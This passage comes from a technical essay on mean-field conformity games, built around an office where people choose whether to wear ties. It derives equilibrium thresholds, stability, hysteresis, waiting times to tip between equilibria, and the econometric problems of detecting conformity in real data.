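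The first equation gives the value of a tie. Its wearer gains $Jm$ more per unit of time, accidental changes wear this advantage away at the rate $2k$, and people without a tie recover $w^2/2$ because they can work towards getting one. The second equation balances the number of people changing in each direction. Together they give

$$J = (2k + w)\left(r + 2k + \frac{w}{2}\right).$$

The right side increases with $w$ from $2k(r + 2k)$ at $w = 0$. Below this value of $J$, the even split is the only stationary equilibrium, and above it there are also two equilibria with opposite majorities. Impatience raises the threshold because people make less effort for future benefits. With $r = k = 1$, the threshold is $J = 6$, and at $J = 12$ the majority is 70%.

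The transition requires accidental changes. Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2018) analysed a similar game without them in *Climb on the Bandwagon* and found that the threshold is zero. However little people value conformity, any uneven start eventually leads to unanimity, because nothing pulls the office back towards an even split.

### Which equilibria are stable, and when the office swings

Stability needs a new definition here because people's current behaviour depends on what they expect. The share of ties cannot jump, but the value of a tie can when expectations change. An equilibrium path must therefore start from a value $w$ that is consistent with what happens later. Höfer and Soner call a stationary equilibrium stable if the equilibrium paths converge to it.

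Below the threshold, exactly one path leads from each starting average, and it ends at the even split. Above the threshold, an office that starts away from the even split always ends at one of the two majorities. If $J$ exceeds the threshold by less than $r^2/4$, there is again one path from each start, and it leads to the majority on the side where the office started.

If $J$ exceeds the threshold by more than $r^2/4$, several paths lead out of a nearly even split, and they swing back and forth before settling. With $r = k = 1$ and $J = 12$, each full swing takes about 2.6 units of time and is 3.7 times as large as the one before. An office that starts with 51% of people wearing ties can end with 70% wearing them or 70% not wearing them. People who expect the majority to reverse soon have a reason to change sides early, which helps bring about the reversal.

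The swings last longer when people are more patient. Höfer and Soner also consider the case where people care only about their average payoff over an unlimited time, which corresponds to $r = 0$. The threshold is then $4k^2$, and above it there are infinitely many equilibria in which the office swings around the even split forever. These swings stay the same size, whereas with discounting they grow until the office reaches a majority. The office goes in and out of fashion without any outside cause, even though everyone wants to conform.

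A very distant end date does not remove these swings. When Höfer and Soner end the game with $r = 0$ at a time $T$ and let $T$ grow, some equilibria spend nearly all their time close to a majority, while others keep swinging. The swings can also persist with discounting if how hard it is to change sides depends on the size of the majority. In one version of *Climb on the Bandwagon*, joining the majority becomes harder as it grows and leaving it becomes easier. If changing sides is easy enough overall, the office has a permanent cycle.

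### An entropic cost

Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa, in *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game*, keep the same reward for conformity but charge for control differently. An employee who exerts no control changes sides at rate 1. The employee can choose any other rate $\lambda$, higher or lower, and pays

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\big(\lambda\ln\lambda - \lambda + 1\big)$$

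per unit of time. The bracket is a relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In a short time $dt$ the employee changes with probability $\lambda\,dt$ instead of $dt$. The possibility of a change contributes $\lambda\ln\lambda\,dt$ to the average, and the possibility of no change contributes $(1 - \lambda)\,dt$. The bracket is 0 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.39 at $\lambda = 2$, and approaches 1 for someone who never changes at all.

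The parameter $\beta$ again acts as an inverse temperature. When it is small, control is heavily penalized, so people let their choices drift. As it grows, they control their choices more closely.

To find the best rates, let $v(x)$ be the expected discounted cost of someone whose present choice is $x$, so that $w = v(-1) - v(+1)$ is again the value of wearing a tie. Someone without a tie minimises the cost of control minus $\lambda w$, which gives $\lambda = e^{\beta w/2}$. Someone with a tie minimises the cost of control plus $\lambda w$, which gives $\lambda = e^{-\beta w/2}$. For the flows between the two groups to balance, the ratio of people with ties to people without must be $e^{\beta w}$. The share making choice $x$ is therefore

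$$\rho(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta v(x)}}{Z} .$$

This is the Gibbs rule with the value function $v$ in place of the energy. Hiura and colleagues prove it for any finite number of options. They also prove detailed balance, which means that the flows between every pair of options cancel. With two options the flows cancel in any stationary state, but with three, detailed balance rules out a steady circulation from one option to the next and back to the start. Unlike the energy of a magnet, $v$ depends on people's plans for the future.

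The Gibbs form gives $m = \tanh(\beta w/2)$. What remains is to find $w$. With the best rates, the two costs satisfy

$$r\,v(\pm 1) = \mp\frac{Jm}{2} + \frac{2}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{\mp\beta w/2}\right),$$

and subtracting one equation from the other yields

$$rw = Jm - \frac{4}{\beta}\sinh\frac{\beta w}{2} .$$

Since $\beta w/2 = \operatorname{artanh}(m)$, this becomes an equation for $m$ alone,

$$\frac{\beta J}{2}\,m = r\operatorname{artanh}(m) + \frac{2m}{\sqrt{1 - m^2}} .$$

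The even split always solves it. For any other solution, divide by $m$. The right side then starts at $r + 2$ for small $m$ and grows without limit as $|m|$ approaches 1, so two opposite majorities exist exactly when

$$\beta > \frac{2(r + 2)}{J} .$$

For $r = J = 1$, the threshold is $\beta = 6$. The majority is 72% at $\beta = 6.6$ and 89% at $\beta = 9$. The even split is stable below the threshold and unstable above it, and the two majorities are stable wherever they exist. A state is stable here if, after a small disturbance of the average, people can adjust the value they place on a tie so that the office returns to that state.

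When people are very impatient, the term with $r$ dominates and the equation approaches $m = \tanh(\beta Jm/2r)$. This is the Curie-Weiss equation with $\beta J/2r$ in place of $\beta J$. People who hardly look ahead respond to the present majority, much as they do in the one-shot model.

### Why the thresholds agree and the growth does not

With an accidental rate of $k = 1$, the threshold is $J = 2(r + 2)$ for the quadratic cost and $\beta J = 2(r + 2)$ for the entropic cost. In either game, a small majority $m$ makes a tie worth $w = Jm/(r + 2)$, since discounting and accidental changes erode the advantage. People who value a tie at $w$ then produce a majority of $w/2$ under the quadratic cost and $\beta w/2$ under the entropic cost. Setting this majority equal to $m$ gives the two thresholds.

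Hiura and colleagues show that the two sets of equations become identical when linearised around the even split, if $\beta J$ in one game is matched with $J$ in the other. At $\beta = 1$, the entropic game penalises a small change in one's rate twice as heavily as the quadratic game does. But people on both sides make such changes in the entropic game, while only those on the minority side do in the quadratic game. These two differences cancel.

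Above the threshold the larger terms matter, and they differ. Under the quadratic cost the majority grows as

$$m \approx \frac{J - J_c}{2k(r + 3k)},$$

where $J_c$ is the threshold, so doubling the distance from the threshold doubles the majority. Under the entropic cost, it grows as

$$m \approx \sqrt{\frac{J(\beta - \beta_c)}{2(1 + r/3)}},$$

which is the magnet's square-root law with a different constant. The table gives the share of people in the majority for $r = k = 1$, where "above the threshold" refers to $J$ in the quadratic game and to $\beta J$ in the entropic game and the magnet.

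| Above the threshold | Quadratic cost | Entropic cost | Curie-Weiss magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.4% | 57% | 59% |
| 10% | 53% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 63% | 89% | 93% |
| 100% | 70% | 95% | 98% |

The linear growth has the same cause as in the game with a deadline. In the quadratic game, employees can only speed up their changes, so only those in the minority make an effort, and the response curve starts to flatten at order $m^2$. In the entropic game, employees in the minority speed up while those in the majority slow down, and both rates vary smoothly as the majority changes sides. The response is therefore smooth and reverses sign with the majority, so it has no $m^2$ term and starts to flatten only at order $m^3$.

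The squared effort alone therefore does not explain the linear growth. Suppose people could also lower their rate below 1, at the same quadratic cost. Those without ties would change at rate $1 + w$ and those with ties at rate $1 - w$, so $m$ would equal $w$. Both groups would gain $w^2/2$ by adjusting their rates, so this term would cancel from the value of a tie, leaving $(r + 2)w = Jm$. The response would be a straight line until $w$ reaches 1, when people with ties stop taking them off. Once $J$ passes $r + 2$, the possible majority would jump from zero to unanimity, as it did for uniformly distributed shocks in the one-shot model.

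The threshold thus depends only on how people respond to a tiny majority, while the law of growth depends on the assumed cost of control, which would be hard to observe directly in an office.

### Slow recovery near the threshold

Suppose an evenly split office is just below the threshold, and a few extra people wear ties one day. The excess eventually disappears, but this takes longer the closer the office is to the threshold. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Near the threshold, a small majority gives people almost enough reason to maintain it, so it shrinks slowly.

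In the entropic game with $r = J = 1$, a small deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in 1.6 units of time at $\beta = 5$, in 11 units at $\beta = 5.9$, and in 101 units at $\beta = 5.99$. If nobody exerted any control, it would take half a unit. Hiura and colleagues find that near the threshold this relaxation time is

$$\tau \approx \frac{r}{J\,|\beta - \beta_c|}$$

below $\beta_c$, and half as long for the return to a majority above it. The formula requires $J|\beta - \beta_c|$ to be much smaller than $r^2$. For people who do not discount at all, the linearised equations give a relaxation time that grows only as the inverse square root of the distance from the threshold.

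Since the quadratic game has the same linearised equations, it slows down in the same way. The two games differ exactly at the threshold, where only the larger terms pull the office back. There, Hiura and colleagues obtain

$$|m(t)| \approx \sqrt{\frac{3r}{4(r + 3)\,t}}$$

for the entropic game, so halving the majority takes four times as long. For $r = 1$ it is still 0.043 after 100 units of time. The same calculation for the quadratic cost gives $r/(2(r+3)t)$, or about 0.001 after 100 units.

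### What is known with private types

Neither game has private types, and no one seems to have published a two-option conformity game that has both fixed types and no end date. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) has general results on stationary equilibria, and it points out that they also apply to games with fixed types, because a type that never changes can be treated as part of a player's state. But such results do not show how many equilibria a particular game has.

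*Kuramoto Mean Field Game with Intrinsic Frequencies* (Carmona, Cormier and Soner, 2025) studies the most closely related game, in which players try to synchronise on a circle. Each player has a permanent natural speed and can adjust it, at a penalty, to stay close to the others. In one example, half the players have natural speed $+2$ and half have $-2$. The slope of the response curve at the unsynchronised state rises above 1 when the interaction strength reaches about 11.2, compared with 1.5 if all players had the same speed. Yet synchronised equilibria already exist at a strength of 9. Similarly, in the office with strong types, majorities appear while the slope at the even split is still below 1. The example is only suggestive, though, because a natural speed is not a taste for one of two options.

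*Ruling out multiplicity and indeterminacy* (Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann, 2000) models people who choose between two sectors of the economy and have lasting differences in productivity. If they are similar enough, a stationary state can be unstable and others can exist. If they differ enough, there is one stationary state and one equilibrium path to it. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* argues that this result holds mainly for binary choices, where greater differences between people put a tighter limit on how strongly they can respond to one another.

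For the entropic game, the stationary equations extend to two equally common types without much difficulty. Let an employee gain $x(\tfrac{J}{2}m + \varepsilon_i)$ per unit of time, where $\varepsilon_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Each type then has its own value of wearing a tie, $w_i$. With $D_i = \beta w_i/2$,

$$rD_i + 2\sinh D_i = \beta\left(\frac{Jm}{2} + \varepsilon_i\right), \qquad m = \tfrac12\big(\tanh D_+ + \tanh D_-\big).$$

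In the mixed equilibrium, $D_+ = -D_- = D$, where $rD + 2\sinh D = \beta\varepsilon$. Linearising the game around it shows that it loses stability when

$$\frac{\beta J}{2} > \cosh^2 D\,\big(r + 2\cosh D\big),$$

which reduces to the earlier threshold when $\varepsilon = 0$.

With $r = 1$, the majority appears gradually if $\beta\varepsilon$ is below about 1.6 and abruptly if it is above. At $\beta\varepsilon = 3$, for example, majorities of 81% become possible at $\beta J = 12.8$, while the mixed equilibrium, in which 86% of people follow their own taste, remains stable up to $\beta J = 16.3$. Between these values there are five stationary equilibria, as in the one-shot model with strong types. The calculation does not cover the paths between the equilibria, which could swing as they do without types.

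## Which equilibrium does a population reach, and when does it leave it?

A large population of people who don't plan ahead moves to the stable equilibrium on its side of the nearest tipping point. It stays there until incentives change enough to remove that equilibrium, or until many people happen to change their minds at about the same time. Such a coincidence is common in a small office but practically impossible in a town. Any finite group of people who do plan ahead has only one equilibrium, even where the game with infinitely many players has several, and the initial majority largely determines what it is.

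### Reconsidering at random moments

Suppose each employee reconsiders at random moments, on average once a day, and then chooses with the logit probability for the present average $m$. The average among those who like ties then drifts towards $\tanh(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon))$, and the average among those who dislike them towards $\tanh(\beta(Jm - \varepsilon))$. Taking the mean of the two groups gives

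$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R(m) - m ,$$

where $R$ is the response curve from the one-shot model.

For a given starting share of tie-wearers, the outcome doesn't depend on who they are. With $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta J = 2.2$, a large office that starts with 70% in ties moves to 92%, whether that 70% includes everyone who likes ties or everyone who dislikes them.

This simplicity depends on everyone reconsidering equally often. In the opinion model of Collet and colleagues, people respond to a perceived majority. They change an opinion sooner if it conflicts with both the majority and their reference group, and keep it longer if it agrees with both. The population's path then depends on the perceived average opinion, the real average, and how well opinions match people's groups, so two populations with the same split of opinion can develop differently.

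Near the mixed equilibrium, small disturbances in this model grow or shrink without oscillating, because the eigenvalues that govern them are all real. For identical people, an earlier paper proved that almost every starting point leads to one of the two majorities once conformity passes the threshold. For people with types, Collet and colleagues rely on numerical evidence. Their model's long-run distribution has no known formula, so a free energy can't be used to rank its equilibria.

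### Drift at the threshold

At the threshold, a small majority has no first-order tendency to return to an even split, so chance deviations can grow large. The revision equation shows why these deviations develop faster with private types than without them.

If types are assigned at random, one type outnumbers the other by about $\sqrt N$ people. This surplus pushes the average choice in one direction at a steady speed of about $\tanh(\beta\varepsilon)/\sqrt N$, so the deviation after a time $t$ is proportional to $t/\sqrt N$. Random changes of mind largely cancel, so the deviation they produce is proportional to only $\sqrt{t/N}$. The surplus therefore produces a deviation of order $N^{-1/4}$ after a time of order $N^{1/4}$, whereas random changes alone need a time of order $N^{1/2}$.

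If a population of a million has $\beta\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1,000 more of its members like ties than dislike them, then after 100 days at the threshold this surplus has moved the average by about 0.046. Random changes alone would typically have moved it by 0.013. Collet and colleagues prove that the deviation grows linearly on this time scale, with a random slope. The slope is zero without types. On the longer time scale, the deviation wanders at random, and a force proportional to its cube holds it back.

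### Lasting tastes and daily moods

An office whose employees have fixed tastes can have the same response curve as one whose identical employees draw a new taste each time they reconsider their choice. If both offices are large and start with the same average choice, they follow the same path to the same equilibrium.

Once the first office reaches an equilibrium, nobody there switches between wearing a tie and not wearing one. With no chance deviations to build on, the office stays in that equilibrium until something outside it changes. In the second office, at $\beta J = 1.5$ and with 93% in ties, about 13% of the employees still switch on any given day.

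The offices also react differently to a changing incentive. If a manager gradually praises ties more, employees with lasting tastes put them on in order of preference, and nobody takes one off while the praise keeps rising. Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, points out that this holds whenever all influences push towards conformity. In the second office, individuals keep switching in both directions, though the average number wearing ties rises.

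### Jumps, and the way back

Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, illustrates sudden change with a restaurant that people like better when it is busy. Let $\varphi$ be the share of potential customers who go, $p$ the price, and $J$ the extra amount that a full restaurant is worth compared with an empty one. In this example only, $h$ is what a person would pay to eat in an empty restaurant. People go if $h$ exceeds $p - J\varphi$, so in equilibrium

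$$\varphi = P(h > p - J\varphi).$$

Suppose $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean €20 and standard deviation €4, and $J$ is €16. Several equilibria are possible because $J$ exceeds 2.5 standard deviations. At a price of €28, the restaurant can be busy, with 97% of potential customers, or nearly empty, with 3%. The tipping point between them is at 50%.

If the owner of the busy restaurant raises the price slowly, attendance falls gradually to 83% at €29.46. Beyond that price the busy equilibrium no longer exists, and attendance collapses to about 1%. Returning to €29 or €28 doesn't bring the customers back, because the quiet equilibrium exists at those prices too. Attendance rises only to 17% as the owner cuts the price to €26.54, and just below that price it jumps to 99%. Physicists call this dependence on past prices hysteresis.

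The same happens in the office when the common bias changes. At $\beta J = 1.5$ and without types, the office jumps to nearly everyone wearing a tie when $\beta h$ rises past $0.208$, and it jumps back only when $\beta h$ falls below $-0.208$. To undo the first jump, the manager has to discourage ties about as strongly as they once had to praise them.

If customers have lasting tastes, the collapse is a chain of individual departures. One person who stops going makes the restaurant slightly less attractive to everyone, and a few others who were close to indifferent leave as well. On average, each departure directly causes

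$$n = J f(p - J\varphi)$$

further departures, where $f$ is the density of $h$. This is also the slope of the response curve at the equilibrium. Each of those departures causes $n$ more, so the average chain has $1/(1-n)$ people in it. At €28, $n$ is 0.27 and an average chain has 1.4 people. At €29.40, $n$ is 0.83 and it has 5.7. When $n$ reaches 1, a chain can empty the restaurant.

The sizes of these chains vary widely around their average. Bouchaud shows that the probability of a chain of $s$ people falls only as $s^{-3/2}$, up to a size of order $1/(1-n)^2$. Close to the collapse, most departures therefore have little effect, but a few cause large losses even though the price has hardly changed. The owner would often find no outside cause for these losses.

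How smoothly attendance changes depends on the spread of tastes and on who responds to whom. When everyone responds to the overall average and tastes vary a lot, attendance follows the same smooth curve up and down, so there is no hysteresis. When people respond to only a few neighbours, there can be hysteresis without a jump. In *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis*, Sethna, Dahmen and Perković simulate spins on a cubic grid that flip as soon as flipping lowers their energy. When they raise and lower the external field, the magnetisation traces a loop, even if the random fields vary widely. It jumps only if the standard deviation of the random fields is below 2.16 times the influence of one neighbour, or 0.36 times the influence of all six. When every spin responds equally to all the others, the limit is 0.80 times their combined influence.

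Bouchaud argues that fixed preferences produce a strong dependence on history, with many possible states beyond those on the main loop. This also depends on the network. In a large all-to-all population without noise, the average determines who wears a tie, so there are only as many states as solutions of $m = R(m)$. If the manager stops praising ties and reverses course before the jump, the office goes back along the path it came by. On a grid, reversing the field partway starts a smaller loop inside the main one, because the average no longer determines who has switched.

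### Leaving by chance

When people's momentary tastes keep changing, a population can also leave a stable equilibrium without any change in incentives. In an office of 100 people at $\beta J = 1.5$, the number wearing ties has to fall from 93 to 50 to reach the tipping point. After each drop, the employees who reconsider are more likely to restore the majority than to reduce it further, so reaching 50 takes a long run of unlikely choices.

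If people respond to one another's actual choices with logit probabilities, the population spends time near each average in proportion to $e^{-NG(m)}$, apart from a slowly varying factor. Here $G$ is the free energy, whose low points are the stable equilibria. The expected time to leave an equilibrium therefore grows as

$$e^{N\Delta G}, \qquad \Delta G = G(\text{tipping point}) - G(\text{equilibrium}).$$

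For the majority of 93%, $\Delta G$ is

$$\ln\cosh(1.5 \times 0.859) - \tfrac12 \times 1.5 \times 0.859^2 \approx 0.115 .$$

The factor is about $10^5$ for 100 people and $10^{50}$ for 1,000. The time a norm lasts is this exponential factor times a constant that doesn't grow with the population, which here is about 11 days if each person reconsiders once a day. An office of 100 would thus keep its dress norm for about a million days, or 3,000 years.

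The table gives the barrier $\Delta G$ for other cases. Where there are types, exactly half the people like ties.

| $\beta J$ | $\beta\varepsilon$ | $\beta h$ | Equilibrium to leave | Barrier per person | Factor for 100 people | Factor for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | majority of 75% | 0.0067 | 2 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | majority of 93% | 0.115 | $10^5$ | $10^{50}$ |
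| 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% in ties | 0.042 | 70 | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 95% in ties | 0.213 | $2 \times 10^9$ | $10^{92}$ |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | even split | 0.0033 | 1.4 | 26 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | majority of 92% | 0.034 | 30 | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |

Just above the threshold, an office of 100 changes sides easily. Even a stable equilibrium can be short-lived in a small group, as the fifth row shows. With strong types and $\beta J = 2.2$, a group of 100 returns to the even split after small disturbances, but chance soon carries it away. A group of 10,000 with balanced types would stay there almost indefinitely.

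Bouchaud uses this waiting time to criticise conclusions drawn from equilibrium alone. He considers a technology that pays off once most people have it, such as home solar heating, and whose cost falls steadily. Once the cost $C$ is below $J$, everyone would be better off if they all adopted it. But if choices contain little noise, almost nobody adopts until the cost has fallen to zero, because the time needed to reach the better equilibrium by chance grows exponentially with the population. He notes that Brock and Durlauf do not discuss this waiting time. He also concedes that solar heating fits the model badly, because households can't easily switch back and forth as the model assumes.

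His proposed remedies all lower the barrier. An advertising campaign can get people to move together instead of independently. Ambiguous information adds noise to their choices. Splitting people into smaller groups lowers the barrier because it is proportional to the number of people who influence each other directly.

A better equilibrium can also spread from one place to another when people respond mainly to their neighbours. A few early adopters make no difference to a large population in a one-shot model where everyone influences everyone else, but when influence is local, a district that has already switched puts pressure on the streets around it. Bouchaud therefore suggests subsidising or requiring the change in a few places first. The waiting time then no longer depends on the size of the whole population, because only one patch has to grow large enough to spread.

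### What the very long run selects

If the population has unlimited time, it visits every equilibrium, so what matters is where it spends most of that time. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume proposed a model in which people revise their choices one at a time with logit probabilities. When the influence between any two people is equally strong in both directions, the long-run distribution in such a model is the Gibbs distribution, and a large population spends almost all of its time near the lowest point of $G$.

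*Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, by Blume and Durlauf, compares several notions of equilibrium for such choices. The equilibria of Brock and Durlauf's model always exist, as do Nash equilibria and the long-run distributions of models in which people revise their choices. A Gibbs equilibrium, a joint distribution of everyone's choices like the magnet's, typically does not exist unless people are very similar. One reason is that if one employee's momentary tastes vary less than another's, that employee responds more strongly to the other than the other does in return, and no energy function can describe the pair.

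Also in 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob proposed one model, and Peyton Young another, in which people choose the best option but occasionally make a mistake. These models select the equilibrium that takes the most simultaneous mistakes to leave, as the noise-free office with $J = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ illustrates.

With 50 of 100 people in ties, about 15 others have to put one on by mistake before everyone who dislikes ties prefers to wear one. Starting from 100 ties, about 35 people have to take theirs off by mistake before those who dislike ties prefer to go without. If everyone reconsiders each morning and errs with probability 1%, the probability on a given morning is roughly $10^{-18}$ for the switch to unanimity and $10^{-43}$ for the switch back. In the long run the office is therefore unanimous nearly all the time, although getting there from an even split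 would take far longer than the age of the universe. In general, the population spends most of its time in unanimity if $\varepsilon$ is below $J/2$, the same condition as for the magnet without noise.

These long-run results depend on the order in which one takes several quantities to their limits.

- **Time and population.** For a population of fixed size, waiting long enough leads to the lowest point of $G$ whatever the start. If the population grows without limit first, the waiting time becomes infinite, and the population stays at the equilibrium it first reached.
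- **Noise and population.** At $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta J = 2.05$, a very large population with this amount of noise spends almost all of its time near an even split. Since $\varepsilon/J$ is 0.488, just below one half, a population of fixed size whose noise shrinks to zero spends almost all of its time in unanimity instead.

The first of these matters more in practice. A prediction that holds only after $10^{50}$ days is useless for a town, and the town's history is a better guide. For a committee of ten, the long-run distribution may describe its behavior over a single year.

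### When people plan: the theorem without types

The game with a deadline has only one equilibrium for any finite number $N$ of players, provided that each player can see everyone's current choice and change their own at any moment. The players' expected payoffs satisfy a system of differential equations, solved backwards in time from the known rewards at the deadline, and this system has exactly one solution.

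For players without types, Cecchin and colleagues determined what this single equilibrium becomes as $N$ grows. The central step of their proof is to show that players in the majority never try to leave it. Everyone knows that being in the majority is better at the deadline, so just before it, members of the majority stay and only members of the minority try to switch. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start, so the initial majority never shrinks.

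This rules out the reversals that shared expectations make possible in the infinite game. In the finite game, players respond to the actual count at every moment, and as long as a majority wears ties, nobody wearing one has a reason to take it off. When 62.5% start in ties and $T = 2$, only one of the infinite game's three equilibria remains, the one with about 95% in ties.

The proof tracks the value of wearing a tie, $Z(s, m)$, when a time $s$ remains and the present average is $m$. In a very large population this function satisfies

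$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\left(\frac{m\,Z|Z|}{2} - \frac{Z^2}{2}\right) = 0, \qquad Z(0, m) = 2m .$$

Equations of this kind also describe shock waves, and their solutions can develop jumps. Here a jump forms at $m = 0$ once more than half a unit of time remains. With two units left, the value of a tie changes from $-0.63$ to $+0.63$ as the count passes the halfway mark. After a jump forms, the equation has several solutions, and an extra requirement called the entropy condition selects one. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite game leads to this solution.

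They also give the speed of convergence. Players' expected costs differ from their limits by at most a constant divided by $N$, and the paths of individual choices differ from theirs by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$. The constants grow without bound as the starting average approaches 0, so when the initial majority is slight, the population must be much larger for the limit to describe it well.

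The theorem doesn't cover a population that starts evenly split. Cecchin and colleagues expect such a population to end in either majority with equal probability, as happens in a related game that François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom studied.

The selected outcome is also the one that a planner steering the whole population would choose, but this does not hold in every model. In the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, the selected outcomes do not minimize the cost for a representative player.

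### When people plan: simulations with types

No theorem of this kind exists for the model with private types, so Dai Pra and colleagues solved the equations numerically for small groups. The number of equations rises from 1,024 for 30 players to 3,844 for 60. In the first series of experiments, they computed equilibrium strategies for 30 players with a starting average of 0.25. They then simulated 100 runs for each of several values of stubbornness and of the deadline.

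The group's average always ended close to a coherent equilibrium, which keeps the initial majority. Whether the majority became large enough to override types depended on $\varepsilon$ and $T$.

- At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, people dressed to taste when the deadline was short. As it lengthened, the majority grew continuously until it overrode types.
- At $\varepsilon = 0.52$, the group moved to a large majority as soon as one became possible. When the deadline was later still, it returned to dressing by taste.
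- At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, people dressed to taste at every deadline.

The changes were gradual in these simulations, which Dai Pra and colleagues suspect is an effect of having only 30 players.

One proposed rule is that, among the coherent equilibria, the group reaches the one that is least bad for the people whose type opposes the initial majority. If most people start out wearing ties, these are the people who dislike ties. They would always prefer a majority without ties, but that isn't available, so the choice is between a large and a small majority with ties.

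When the deadline is very long, effort hardly matters. People who dislike ties get $\varepsilon$ if everyone dresses to taste and $1 - \varepsilon$ if everyone wears a tie, so they do better in a unanimous office if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With a shorter deadline, the effort of taking off a tie also counts. At $\varepsilon = 0.52$, this effort leaves them better off with the large majority until about $T = 8.9$, which lies in the range where the simulated group changed over.

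In the second series, Dai Pra and colleagues used 60 players and twelve combinations of starting average, stubbornness and deadline. The largest gap between the simulated average and the rule's prediction was 0.038, about half the standard deviation between runs. It occurred at $T = 2.3$, $m_0 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the rule predicts 0.855 and the simulation gave 0.817.

The rule is a conjecture. The simulations show that the group doesn't just pick the outcome with the lowest total cost for its members, which would always be the largest majority. But they don't exclude another rule, suggested by the theorem without types, in which the group reaches the outcome that is best for the planner. The planner counts half the square of the final average plus the match with people's types. For $\varepsilon = 0.52$ and a starting average of 0.25, the planner's preferred outcome changes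 from a large majority to dressing by taste at about $T = 8.3$. This is close to 8.9, and a gradual transition among 30 players can hardly separate the two values. The planner's rule extends the theorem more naturally, but the conjectured rule has the advantage of describing who benefits.

All of these results assume that chance affects each player separately. *Finite state mean field games with Wright Fisher common noise* (Bayraktar, Cecchin and colleagues, 2021) considers shocks that hit everyone at once, modeled by randomly reshuffling the weights of players' choices in the average. If a further force keeps the population away from unanimity, even the game with infinitely many players has a single solution, so players' expectations alone can no longer decide between several outcomes. The equilibria of finite groups converge to this solution.

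## Has any of this been measured in real groups?

Economists and physicists have fitted the choice equation to weddings, smoking, school tests and medical treatment, and most of their estimates lie above the threshold for several equilibria. These estimates are weak evidence that the groups have several equilibria, because the fitting methods can produce similar numbers even when people don't influence each other. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoff for conforming, but for the same reason they can't measure how strong conformity is outside the laboratory.

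Tests of any kind are scarce. Castellano and colleagues reviewed the physics of social behaviour and found far more models than measurements. They complained that physicists had justified many of the models with "vague plausibility arguments".

### Why people in a group act alike

Suppose an economist finds that ties are common in some offices and rare in others. Employees may be copying one another, but they would also dress alike if they shared circumstances, such as a strict manager or a cold building, or if formal companies attracted people who already liked ties.

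The economist Charles Manski called one version of this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movement alone which causes which. Let $W$ measure an office's circumstances, and suppose that the average choice responds to them and to itself in a straight line:

$$m = a + Jm + cW, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{a + cW}{1 - J}.$$

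Data on many offices show how much $m$ changes per unit of $W$, which is $c/(1-J)$. With $a = 0$, an office with $J = 0$ and $c = 1$ has the same $m$ at every $W$ as one with $J = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, so no amount of data on $m$ and $W$ can distinguish the two.

### What a curved response adds

Binary choices escape the reflection problem in principle because their response is curved. Brock and Durlauf's equation, with circumstances added, is

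$$\operatorname{artanh}(m) = \beta h + \beta cW + \beta J m .$$

An economist who knows $m$ and $W$ for many groups can estimate $\beta c$ and $\beta J$ by regression, as long as $m$ is not a straight-line function of $W$. Two values of $W$ are too few, because a straight line passes through any two points.

If offices have $W = 0$, 1, 2 and 3, where a higher $W$ means a colder building, then with $\beta J = 0.5$ and $\beta c = 0.3$ the shares of people in ties are 50%, 75%, 87.6% and 93.5%. Without conformity, and with $\beta c = 0.55$, they are 50%, 75%, 90.0% and 96.4%. The evidence for conformity is the gap of two or three percentage points between the two cases at $W = 2$ and $W = 3$. That gap could have a different cause if the momentary shocks did not follow the logistic distribution. Volpe gives conditions for estimating the shocks' distribution from the data as well, but they require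 a personal characteristic that affects the choice and varies without limit.

The curve improves least on a straight line when groups are fairly balanced. Between shares of 30% and 70%, the two differ by at most about a third of a percentage point, whereas chance typically moves the share in a group of 100 by five points.

Conformity can be easier to identify when there are several equilibria. If two offices have identical circumstances but 93% of people wear ties in one and 7% in the other, $m$ is not a function of $W$, and conformity is an obvious explanation. Blume and colleagues discuss such cases. The argument holds only if $W$ includes every circumstance that matters, because an unrecorded difference between the offices' managers would also explain the data.

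Multiple equilibria also make estimation harder. The same parameters then allow two or three averages for each group, so finding the parameters that make the data most probable means computing every equilibrium for each trial value. The best fit can jump from one equilibrium to another as the parameters change. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, avoid this by taking each group's observed average as the equilibrium that its members responded to. Given that average, each person's choice follows the ordinary logit formula.

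In their simulations, this shortcut took under two seconds on average, compared with more than two and a half minutes for the full search. It also doesn't require assuming which equilibrium groups choose. When some simulated groups were in the middle equilibrium, estimates of $J$ were typically off by 0.75 with a method that ruled out that equilibrium, and by 0.08 with the shortcut.

### Chance differences that look like conformity

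The shortcut has a cost in small groups, because the observed average differs by chance from the one people expected. Suppose an economist regresses $\operatorname{artanh}$ of the observed average on the average itself. Let $V$ be the variance of the true averages that circumstances don't already account for, and $U$ the variance that chance adds. If the averages don't vary too widely, the regression gives approximately

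$$\frac{V}{V+U}\,\beta J \;+\; \frac{U}{V+U}\cdot\frac{1}{1-m^2} .$$

The first term contains the true strength of conformity. The second term arises because a chance deviation appears on both sides of the equation. The slope of artanh, $1/(1-m^2)$, is never below 1, so chance differences pull the estimate towards a value at or above the threshold for several equilibria, even if people ignore each other.

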